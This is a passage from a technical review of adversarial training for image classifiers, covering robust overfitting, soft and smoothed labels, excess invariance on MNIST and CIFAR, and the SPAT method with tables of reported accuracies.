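Another explanation attributes robust overfitting to images that are hard to classify even before an attack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. After the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest 10,000 training images just as it began to fall on the test set. A network trained on all the images could correctly classify up to 100% of the hardest 5,000 under attack, but a network trained without those 5,000 classified none of them correctly, so the first network must have memorised them.

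Leaving out the hardest 10,000 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. When Lee and colleagues also gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels, robust accuracy hardly changed, whereas random labels on the easiest 5,000 steadily reduced it. The inherited labels of the hardest images therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness. Drift could be the reason if attacks had already made those labels nearly useless, but the network might instead be unable to learn robust features from these images.

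Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer evidence for the second reading. For each of four network types, they trained 60 models using six methods and ten random starting points, then counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack when each model was at its peak. The count was 8,979 of 50,000 images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, the largest. If drift had erased the class from the other 7,420 or so images, the larger networks should have failed on them too. The comparison is imperfect because each attack was designed against the model it targeted, so the models saw different altered images. But attacks on more robust models tend to add more visible class content, which would make drift a bigger problem for the larger networks.

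A small perturbation is enough to change how a model classifies an image near its decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, selected the images that the model misclassified under an attack of less than 0.8/255, then trained on them with weaker perturbations or none. Robustness barely changed, but clean accuracy depended on the perturbation strength. If drift mainly affects these images, it may reduce clean accuracy more than robustness. However, the researchers selected the images by the model's boundary, and many may not look ambiguous to people.

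Most of these accounts involve memorisation. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), networks trained with some random labels reached their best test accuracy before they fitted the wrong ones. With no random labels, robust accuracy still fell late in training. Dong and colleagues would reply that the attack adds wrong labels even to a perfectly labelled dataset. The learning curve alone cannot show whether a network is memorising wrong labels or correct labels on hard images.

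### Replacing the inherited label

If the label is the problem, a better label should help. Dong and colleagues first trained a classifier adversarially in the usual way, then trained a second one on targets that combine the first classifier's prediction with the inherited label:

$$\lambda \, f(x'; T) + (1 - \lambda) \, \mathbf{y}$$

Here $f(x'; T)$ is the first classifier's prediction for the altered image after its scores are divided by a temperature $T$. A temperature above 1 makes the prediction less confident. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the target comes from the prediction rather than the inherited label $\mathbf{y}$. For CIFAR-10, an automatic search on attacked validation images gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$.

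Suppose the first classifier gives an altered horse the probabilities below:

| | Horse | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier's prediction | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| After applying the temperature | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Inherited label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New target | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Under the inherited label, the second classifier can always lower its loss by assigning "horse" a higher probability. With the new target, its loss is lowest when that probability is 0.57, and training no longer pushes it to treat every trace of a dog as evidence for "horse".

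The method nearly eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training target | Best | Final | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Combined, with $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| Combined, with automatic settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

The final model gained 7.38 points, but early stopping would have provided most of that gain, and the best checkpoint improved by only 1.70 points. The drop from the best checkpoint to the final model also shrank to 0.12 points on CIFAR-100 and disappeared on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

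Dong and colleagues acknowledged that the first classifier may poorly estimate the true label distribution, and that a single temperature and weight can correct its average confidence but not its errors on individual images. The first classifier also learned from inherited labels, so its uncertainty reflects both real ambiguity and its own weaknesses. In the CIFAR-10 count by Bartoldson and colleagues, most of the attacked images that the model misclassified were still recognisable to at least one rater. Labels taken from such a model's predictions would show uncertainty on many images that people find clear.

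### Soft labels without a second training run

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. Soft labels are targets that spread probability over several classes. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) avoids the extra computation of a separate teacher by using a running average of the student's own parameters. This average is a poor teacher early in training, so a high temperature makes its predictions nearly uniform. The temperature then falls, and the weight on the teacher's prediction rises.

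The method also keeps the inherited class as the most probable class in the target. If the teacher prefers another class, the weight on the teacher's prediction drops by the difference between the two classes' probabilities. For example, if the inherited class is horse, the usual weight is 0.8, and the teacher gives 0.3 to horse, 0.6 to dog and 0.1 to truck, the weight drops to 0.5 and the target becomes 0.65 for horse, 0.30 for dog and 0.05 for truck. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.81% to 50.38%, and the final robust accuracy rose from 43.19% to 47.18%. The remaining drop from best to final is 3.20 points, much more than the 0.25 that Dong and colleagues reported for their method, though the training runs differed in other ways.

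More recent work shows that how much soft labels help depends on whether the teacher is uncertain about the images that the student cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. Students of the teacher that was confident on those images lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, compared with 0.53 points for students of the teacher that was uncertain. Across many public models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also attributes the return of robust overfitting to overconfident teachers, whose labels make the student's results under attack depend more heavily on the particular training sample.

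Wang and colleagues used a consistency target instead. They made two random variants of each photograph, attacked both and blended the results. The model's prediction for the blend had to match a blend of its predictions for the two unattacked variants. Unlike a fixed label, this target allows the prediction to change gradually as the image changes.

### Whether better labels are evidence of drift

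Soft labels can help even if every inherited label is correct. In a simple linear model with three classes, Wei and colleagues proved that adversarial training beyond a certain radius drives the weight on shared features to zero, and that label smoothing raises this radius. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over the others. All the labels in this model are right, and the soft ones help only by making shared features less costly. (Smoothing the label inside the attack is a different intervention, because it changes the altered images themselves.)

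In Wu and colleagues' method, the teacher's targets are computed from the original photograph. For a given teacher, every altered version inside the ball therefore gets the same target, whether the attack has left a horse intact or turned it into a dog. The resulting gains cannot come from labels that change with the perturbation, but they could come from labels that express how ambiguous the original was.

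Lee and colleagues used even less information. They smoothed each label in proportion to the difficulty of the unaltered image and divided the removed probability evenly among the other classes, so the target for a doglike horse gave "dog" no more probability than "truck". Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with a strong attack called Adaptive Auto Attack, rose from 51.80% to 54.03%. In a separate comparison, the method reached 53.98%, while distillation combined with weight averaging reached 53.49%. A label can therefore improve robustness without indicating which class the attack added.

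General regularisation does not fully explain the gain either. When Lee and colleagues applied the same average amount of smoothing equally to all images, robust accuracy reached only 51.99%, so the gain depends on which images have their labels softened. Drift would predict this if hard images are also the ones that attacks most easily make ambiguous, as the $1 - q$ term in Theorem 4.3 suggests. Memorisation also predicts it, because a softer target makes the network less likely to memorise an image that it cannot learn.

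Human labels could separate these explanations. Attacks generated anew for every batch would need endless labelling, but the fixed set of 5,000 altered images used by Dong and colleagues is small enough to label. One network could train on the distribution of people's answers for the altered images, another on their answers for the originals, and a third on labels as uncertain as the first network's but with the rival classes chosen at random. If the first network overfitted much less than the other two, that would be good evidence that shifted labels cause at least part of the overfitting.

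## When a classifier ignores real changes of class

Robust overfitting is visible in the test score because it lowers robust accuracy. Wrong inherited labels can also cause a failure that raises the score, which researchers call excess invariance. If an attack turns a horse into a dog and training keeps the label "horse", the classifier learns to keep predicting "horse" after the class has changed.

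### Two kinds of error

Take an image $x$ that people and the classifier $f$ both assign to class $y$, and an altered image $x'$ within the radius. Two different errors are possible:

$$\text{Sensitivity error:} \quad f(x') \ne y \ \text{ and } \ h(x') = y$$

$$\text{Invariance error:} \quad f(x') = y \ \text{ and } \ h(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}$$

For an altered horse, the cases are as follows.

| | People still see a horse | People now see a dog |
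|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "horse" | Correct | Invariance error |
| Classifier answers "dog" | Sensitivity error | Correct |

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's prediction on a perturbed image with the original image's label. This works when the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged. When the perturbation changes the class, robust accuracy counts the old class as correct and the new one as an error. The formal definition of a sensitivity error by Tramèr and colleagues has the same problem, because it assumes that the perturbed image keeps its original label, $h(x') = y$.

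Training with a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation, replaces sensitivity errors with invariance errors. In the earlier example, images lie on a line, with cats below 1 and dogs above 1, so a training cat at 0.8 has an $\varepsilon^*$ of 0.2. A standard classifier with its boundary at 0.9 makes a sensitivity error by classifying a cat at 0.93 as a dog. Training with a radius of 0.15 corrects this by moving the boundary to at least 0.95. Training with a radius of 0.3 moves the boundary to at least 1.1, which causes an invariance error because a dog at 1.05 is now classified as a cat. If the training set has no dogs below 1.4, the classifier can make this error and still fit all the training data.

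*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studies classifiers of graph data rather than images. It uses the term "over-robustness" for a classifier keeping its prediction after the input's true class has changed. It uses a reference classifier instead of human labels to determine when the class has changed.

### Early demonstrations

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) first described excess invariance in standard models. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image's pixel values into the same number of output values. The first few are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same class scores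 as the first.

This worked on both MNIST and ImageNet. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of some common networks, so a weak classifier was not the cause. A gradient-based version of the attack also succeeded on an ordinary network that cannot run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. However, they did not limit the size of their changes or test adversarially trained models.

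*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) made the link to adversarial training, arguing that robustness to norm-bounded perturbations can itself cause invariance errors. The extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "cat". No perturbation can change its output, but it is wrong whenever a perturbation turns a cat into a dog.

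A more realistic example is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes smaller than 0.5 rarely affect the thresholded image. But an attack can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.49. People can see the stroke, but the threshold removes it, so the classifier's output doesn't change.

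Searching for only one kind of error can miss such flaws. In another example from the 2019 paper, points lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. It is almost 100% accurate on test points, but an attacker can move any inner point to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still label it "inner". A search for sensitivity errors that keeps points on their own sphere finds none on the inner sphere.

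### Building a new digit within the radius

The same five researchers expanded this work in the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust at large radii. Their max-norm attack starts with a test digit and takes training digits from a different chosen class, such as 4 or 7 if the test digit is a 1. It makes many versions of these training digits by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide, shearing them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%. People should still recognise the same digit after any of these changes. Finally, the attack picks the version closest to the test digit and moves every pixel of the test digit towards it by at most $\varepsilon$.

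MNIST digits are white on black. An attack with a radius of 0.4 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.4 to add a new stroke, and can lower a white pixel from 1 to no lower than 0.6 to remove an old one. The new strokes are therefore still dimmer than what remains of the old ones, which may explain why many of these attacks fail.

Another version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. An image generator then estimates which result looks most like the new class. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. Neither version uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test any model.

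One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered test digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Share of images with a new human label |
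|---|---|
| Max norm, 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Max norm, 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| Max norm, 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Max norm, 0.4, handmade | 88% |
| Few changed pixels, automatic | 55% |

The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much a weak attack can understate the problem. The automatic attack finds only some of the class changes that a radius of 0.4 allows, just as a weak PGD attack finds only some sensitivity errors.

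The 21% may be too high under the 70% rule. The 2019 paper reported the same rate in its table, but according to its text, 14 out of 100 images had an agreed new label. Since Tramèr and colleagues selected images for their model tests by the most common answer, the 21% probably includes images on which fewer than 70% of viewers agreed. The difference has little effect on the main result, because people clearly read some digits differently at 0.3 and most of the handmade ones differently at 0.4.

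### Robust models and the new human labels

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the automatically altered digits that people had given a new label. ABS is a defence that models what each digit looks like, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning each pixel black or white. The table shows each model's robust accuracy and how often it agreed with the new human labels.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
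|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD-trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The two models with high robust accuracy at 0.3 never agreed with people on the digits altered at that radius. The standard model agreed with them more often, although it had no robust accuracy. Agreement was higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter a model's answer.

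These percentages come from small samples, with only 21 relabelled images at 0.3, so an agreement of 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on the choice of standard model. In the 2019 paper, the standard model and nearly all the robust models scored 0% on the digits altered at 0.3, so those digits gave no evidence that robust training made classifiers more likely to ignore real changes of class.

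A series of PGD-trained models with the same architecture is more convincing because they differ mainly in training radius. As the radius rose from 0 to 0.4, the models agreed with people less often. The model trained at 0.2 did worse than a standard model on digits altered by 0.3 or more, even though its robust accuracy at 0.3 was only 6%. Excess invariance therefore extends beyond the training radius, where adversarial training gives little protection against sensitivity errors.

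Certified training does not avoid the problem. Zhang, Chen and others trained a model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. On all 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the model gave the inherited label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. People had relabelled 37 of these digits, so a model that always gave the inherited label would have agreed with them on about 63%. On the handmade digits the agreement was 12%, also as expected from a model that ignored every change of class. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the inherited label, which is wrong for many of these images.

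### Overly robust features

These models classify 99% of unaltered digits correctly despite their excess invariance. This is puzzling, because a classifier that ignores real changes of class should do badly on ordinary test images too. Tramèr and colleagues ask separately how such a model can fit its training data and how it can then generalise to new images.

A classifier can fit the inherited labels because MNIST classes are far apart. Training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so every image within 0.36 of a training digit can take that digit's label without conflict. At a radius of 0.4, only the closest pairs conflict. The images that people would relabel lie between training digits, where no correctly labelled example contradicts the inherited label.

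Generalising requires a feature that predicts the label on new images and withstands perturbations large enough to change the class. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. Their mathematical example has two classes, $z = +1$ and $z = -1$. One input, $x_1 = z/2$, defines the class, so people always go by its sign. Another input, $x_2$, is either +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability

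$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

In the world at large, $k$ is large and $x_2$ is nearly useless for predicting the class. If $k = 100$, $x_2$ matches the class 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble a dataset tend to remove odd images and standardise the rest, which can strengthen accidental correlations. If $k = 1.1$ in the dataset, $x_2$ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

| Input used by the classifier | Clean accuracy in the dataset | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.6 | Accuracy outside the dataset |
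|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, which defines the class | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $x_2$, which correlates with it | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 50.5% |

(These figures leave out the small share of label errors in the original model, as well as a set of weak inputs that make standard classifiers sensitive to tiny perturbations.)

An attack with a radius of 0.4 can move $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.1 but cannot change its sign, so adversarial training favours $x_1$. With a radius of 0.6, the attack can move $x_1$ to −0.1 and $x_2$ from 1 to 0.4. People now see the other class, but a classifier that uses $x_2$ still gives the inherited label. Training therefore favours $x_2$ once the radius exceeds $\varepsilon^*$, which is 0.5 in this example. Clean accuracy then falls by 4.5 points, a drop small enough to be mistaken for the one that normally comes with robustness.

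MNIST may contain features like $x_2$. Tramèr and colleagues suggested the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts this fairly well in MNIST. A perturbation of 0.4 barely changes the count because nearly all pixels are close to black or white.

### Augmentation and relabelled images

If the person training the model knows that $x_2$ is irrelevant, they can randomise it in the training data so that only $x_1$ still correlates with the label. Data augmentation applies this idea to images by adding altered copies with harmless changes, such as rotations and shifts.

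When training models on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each digit in ten random ways, ran 40 PGD steps on each version and kept the strongest adversarial example. The shifts and rotations bring differently labelled digits closer together, which makes it harder for a model to fit inherited labels in large balls. As expected, robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the radius grew. The lower robust accuracy was partly a good sign, because the augmented models also agreed with people more often on digits altered at a radius of 0.4. But models trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than a standard model did.

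A more direct remedy is to train on altered digits with their new human labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to label 500 digits made with the automatic attack and used the most common answer for each digit as its label. They tested how often the classifier agreed with people on the handmade digits.

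| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and relabelled digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image together recovered more than half of the agreement lost to PGD training, but lowered robust accuracy by about ten points. Adding the relabelled digits afterwards instead undid much of the robustness. Human labels were also essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard model with the attack algorithm's labels, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

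The test sets for both kinds of attack had only 100 images, and the results fluctuated during training. The combined model reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement at one earlier point, but choosing that point by its test results would overstate the method's performance. Human labels are also much harder to collect for photographs, and there is no equally simple way to change a photograph's class within a small radius.

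### From digits to photographs

These digits show that robust models can misclassify images inside the perturbation ball, but not how often adversarial training produces such images. The attack selected them because they resemble another class, without using PGD or any model's loss.

The MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are also roughly 10 and 13 times as large as the radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) used for photographs. Dividing by the smallest distance between classes gives a fairer comparison. A radius of 0.4 is 54% of that distance on MNIST, while 8/255 is only 15% of it on CIFAR-10. A radius of 32/255 is 59% of the CIFAR-10 distance, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that some defences designed for that radius were already too invariant. They also cited a study by Sharif and others in which changes of about 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10.

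Addepalli and colleagues found that doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 81.12% to 64.93%, while three other methods lost between 5 and 9 points. They attributed the drop to the conflict between inherited labels and what the altered images show. That is plausible, but larger perturbation balls are harder to fit even when every label is right, so the drop alone does not prove excess invariance.

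The human count at 8/255 by Bartoldson and colleagues could not detect invariance errors, because these can occur only among the images scored as correct, and nobody looked at those. Asking people what those images show would be a useful first check.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for excess invariance in photographs, without keeping the changes within a training radius. Their algorithm moves a source image, such as a goose, towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while trying to keep the classifier's answer the same. Each step is

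$$\Delta x_\perp = \eta \left( \Delta x - \frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\, g \right)$$

where $\Delta x$ is the remaining difference from the target, $g$ is the gradient of the loss for "goose" and $\eta$ sets the step size. Subtracting the part along $g$ leaves a direction that hardly changes the loss, whereas PGD moves along the gradient to raise it. A small correction after each step keeps the confidence high. The final image looks like the terrier, but both standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently call it a goose.

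For the standard ResNet-50, however, the final images differed from their targets by only about 12/255 on average in max norm. Someone who started from the terrier would call the result an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that, without a limit on perturbation size, the same image can be a sensitivity error from one starting point and an invariance error from another.

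Balasubramanian and colleagues also mixed each source image with pairs of its final images in varying proportions. Across these mixtures, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave the source class an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the standard one. With DeiT-S, a different type of network, the adversarially trained model's average was lower than the standard one's, at 0.59 compared with 0.68. The adversarially trained models were trained at a radius of 4/255, and the mixtures lie far outside it, so the results provide little evidence about errors within that radius.

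Tests of internal features suggest the opposite. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal values nearly matched those for a photograph. They asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. For an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, people chose the photograph 96% of the time, compared with 0.17% for the standard version. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* similarly reports that people typically could not recognise images matched to the late stages of standard networks.

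The advantage of robust models had limits. When Nanda and colleagues searched for matching images that looked as different from the photograph as possible, almost every model did badly by an automatic measure of visual similarity. The advantage also does not contradict the MNIST study, because Tramèr and colleagues tested only the final answer and only within a fixed radius. When a digit changes class, a network's internal values can change too little to alter its answer.

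*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) gives better evidence that adversarial training can favour the wrong features in photographs. The study tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models on objects pasted onto new backgrounds, and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten models trained under the ℓ2 norm lost more accuracy than standard models, but only five of the ten trained under the max norm did.

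Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. Under the ℓ2 norm, a classifier that uses background features as well as object features forces an attacker to spread a limited perturbation over more inputs. Under the max norm, the attacker can change every input by the full radius at once, so background features help only if they vary on a larger scale than the object's own features. This matches the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the misleading input is twice as large as the one that defines the class.

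Moayeri and colleagues also added a slight red tint to most CIFAR-10 images in five classes and a green tint to most images in the other five. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the trained models withstood attacks on test images with the same tints. A model can thus gain robust accuracy from a feature unrelated to what the image shows. The experiment does not establish how often this happens with the correlations already in CIFAR-10, or whether it leads to invariance errors at 8/255.

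## Changing the training attack with smoothed labels

Semantics-preserving adversarial training (SPAT), the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps the original image's label in training and changes the attack so that the altered image drifts less in meaning and the label still fits. Soft labels and relabelled digits instead correct the label and leave the altered image as it is.

Lee and colleagues hypothesized that ambiguous training images harm robustness, and thought this might also help explain the excess invariance that Tramèr and colleagues had found on MNIST. On this view, training and testing need different adversarial examples, because researchers can still score an ambiguous image by its dominant class when testing a classifier, but training on that image makes the classifier learn unintended features.

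### A softer label for the attack

SPAT applies label smoothing inside PGD. It takes a share $s$, the smoothing, from the labelled class and divides it evenly among the other $K - 1$ classes:

$$q_y = 1 - s, \qquad q_k = \frac{s}{K-1} \ \text{ for } k \ne y$$

PGD then raises the cross-entropy measured against this smoothed label:

$$L_s(\theta, x', y) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.3, the target for a horse image is 0.7 for "horse" and about 0.033 for each other class. A smoothing of 0 gives ordinary PGD. Only the attack uses the smoothed label; the training loss still uses the inherited label.

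Because SPAT changes only the attack, it works with different training losses. Lee and colleagues combined it with the ordinary loss of Mądry and colleagues, with TRADES and with MART. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, and Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). Both TRADES and MART use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is 0 when the two are identical.

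| Name | Training loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $-\log p_y(x')$ | The inherited label on the altered image |
| TRADES | $-\log p_y(x) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x'))$ | The label on the original image, and a similar prediction for the altered one |
| MART | $-\log p_y(x') - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\right) + \lambda\,(1 - p_y(x))\, \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x'))$ | The inherited label, a weak strongest rival, and a stable prediction, above all for images the classifier finds hard |

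The original methods also use different attacks. Ordinary adversarial training and MART use an attack that raises the cross-entropy on the inherited label. TRADES uses one that raises its KL term, which pushes the prediction on the altered image as far as possible from the prediction on the original. SPAT replaces either attack with the smoothed one.

### When the attack raises the labelled class

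The gradient for the smoothed loss follows in the same way as for ordinary cross-entropy. Since the entries of $\mathbf{q}$ add up to 1,

$$L_s = -\sum_k q_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_z L_s = \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{q}$$

The push on the labelled class is therefore $p_y - (1 - s)$. Ordinary PGD always pushes that class down, but the smoothed attack pushes it down when its probability is below $1 - s$ and up when it is above.

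The table compares the two attacks on three invented photographs of horses, with ten classes and a smoothing of 0.3.

| Photograph | Class | Probability | Push, ordinary PGD | Push, smoothed PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | Horse | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| | Each of nine others | 0.011 | +0.011 | −0.022 |
| Less certain horse | Horse | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| | Dog | 0.27 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
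| | Each of eight others | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Doglike horse | Horse | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| | Dog | 0.60 | +0.60 | +0.57 |
| | Each of eight others | 0.013 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

For the clear horse, each smoothed push is −2 times the ordinary one. PGD uses only the sign of the pixel gradient, so its first step moves every colour value in the opposite direction from ordinary PGD and makes the classifier more confident that the image is a horse. The smoothed loss still rises, because it is lowest when the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.7. If the other classes share the remaining probability equally, the loss is 1.27 at 0.7, 1.42 at 0.90 and 2.05 at 0.99. Lowering the probability of "horse" to 0.1 would raise the loss further, to 2.30, but PGD follows the local slope, which leads it to increase that probability instead.

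Smoothing has much less effect on the doglike horse, where the attack adds almost as much dog as before and removes somewhat less horse. The method therefore best protects the clearest images, which are the least likely to become ambiguous. The middle case is close to the 60% to 70% confidence typical of robust networks. In this case, the attack nearly stops removing the horse but still adds the dog, which could leave the image more mixed.

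Lee and colleagues instead explained the method by saying that smoothing encourages the attack to change pixels that all classes share, so it neither erases the true class nor adds another. The gradient does not support this. The entries of $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{q}$ sum to zero, so a pixel that raises all ten scores equally has a gradient of zero, and PGD does not change it. At high smoothing, the attack suppresses features common to the nine rival classes, which makes the labelled class more likely.

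The TRADES attack fits the same formula. Its gradient is $p(x') - p(x)$, with the classifier's prediction for the original image in place of $\mathbf{q}$. This gradient is zero at the original image, so TRADES adds a little random noise before the first step. Lee and colleagues saw an advantage in a fixed smoothing value because they could control it, whereas the strength of the TRADES attack depends on the model's confidence.

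### Preserved meaning or a weaker attack

To show that smoothing preserves an image's class, Lee and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network at 32/255 with ordinary PGD and with smoothing of 0.2 and 0.8. They judged that the smoothed attacks kept more of the original content, especially at the higher smoothing. One would expect this of any weaker attack, because pushing less hard against the original class leaves more of it visible. A smaller radius would have a similar effect.

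They measured how much the attack weakens. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps of each attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smoothing 0.1 | 57.70% |
| Smoothing 0.2 | 62.93% |
| Smoothing 0.3 | 67.70% |
| Smoothing 0.4 | 72.14% |
| Smoothing 0.5 | 75.57% |
| TRADES attack | 71.58% |

On a standard network, much smaller smoothing values had a large effect, with accuracy rising from 25.3% at 0.00001 to 80.04% at 0.01. The threshold $1 - s$ can explain this, because a smoothing of 0.01 reverses the first step on images that the network classifies with more than 99% confidence. Lee and colleagues also suspected that the two networks differed because of their confidence.

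A weaker attack is acceptable here because the method is meant to reduce drift, but it could improve training for reasons unrelated to what the images show. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) suggests that very hard examples early in training may keep a network from learning good features, and reports better robustness when the attack comes closer to its optimum in the later stages. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) found that weaker training attacks gave better robust accuracy when there were few training samples and the attacks were directed at the class information.

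SPAT departs from the schedule that the earlier of these papers recommends. At the start of training, the classifier has low confidence on most images, so the smoothed attack still pushes the labelled class down. As the classifier grows more confident, more training images pass the threshold, and on those images the attack pushes the labelled class up instead. SPAT therefore tends to weaken the attack late in training, when a strong one is supposed to matter most.

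Two other studies suggest that a weaker attack should do harm at the usual radius. Wang and colleagues trained a small network at 8/255 and selected two equal groups of training images, one that the network misclassified even without an attack and one that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network with a weak one-step attack on one group and ten-step PGD on all other images. Robustness hardly changed when they used the weak attack on the misclassified group, but tended to fall when they used it on the correctly classified group. Smoothing weakens the attack most on images that the network classifies confidently, and these are mainly images it classifies correctly.

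*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) trained more than 150 robust models to compare such choices. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of attack steps in training from 4 to 8 and then to 16 raised robust accuracy from 47.91% to 50.05% and 51.31%. Enlarging the training radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.80% to 51.81%, although a larger radius leaves more room for drift. This gain is small, but it goes against the hypothesis that drift at 8/255 already does noticeable harm.

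### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10, a large image classifier, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART. They tested the networks with FGSM (a single gradient step), 20 steps of ordinary PGD (PGD-20), and 30 steps of the margin attack based on Carlini and Wagner (C&W).

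| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.39% | 59.93% | 56.37% | 54.14% |
| TRADES | 85.97% | 62.29% | 57.32% | 54.38% |
| TRADES with SPAT, smoothing 0.1 | 84.60% | 61.46% | 58.22% | 54.97% |
| MART | 83.70% | 61.93% | 58.46% | 53.28% |
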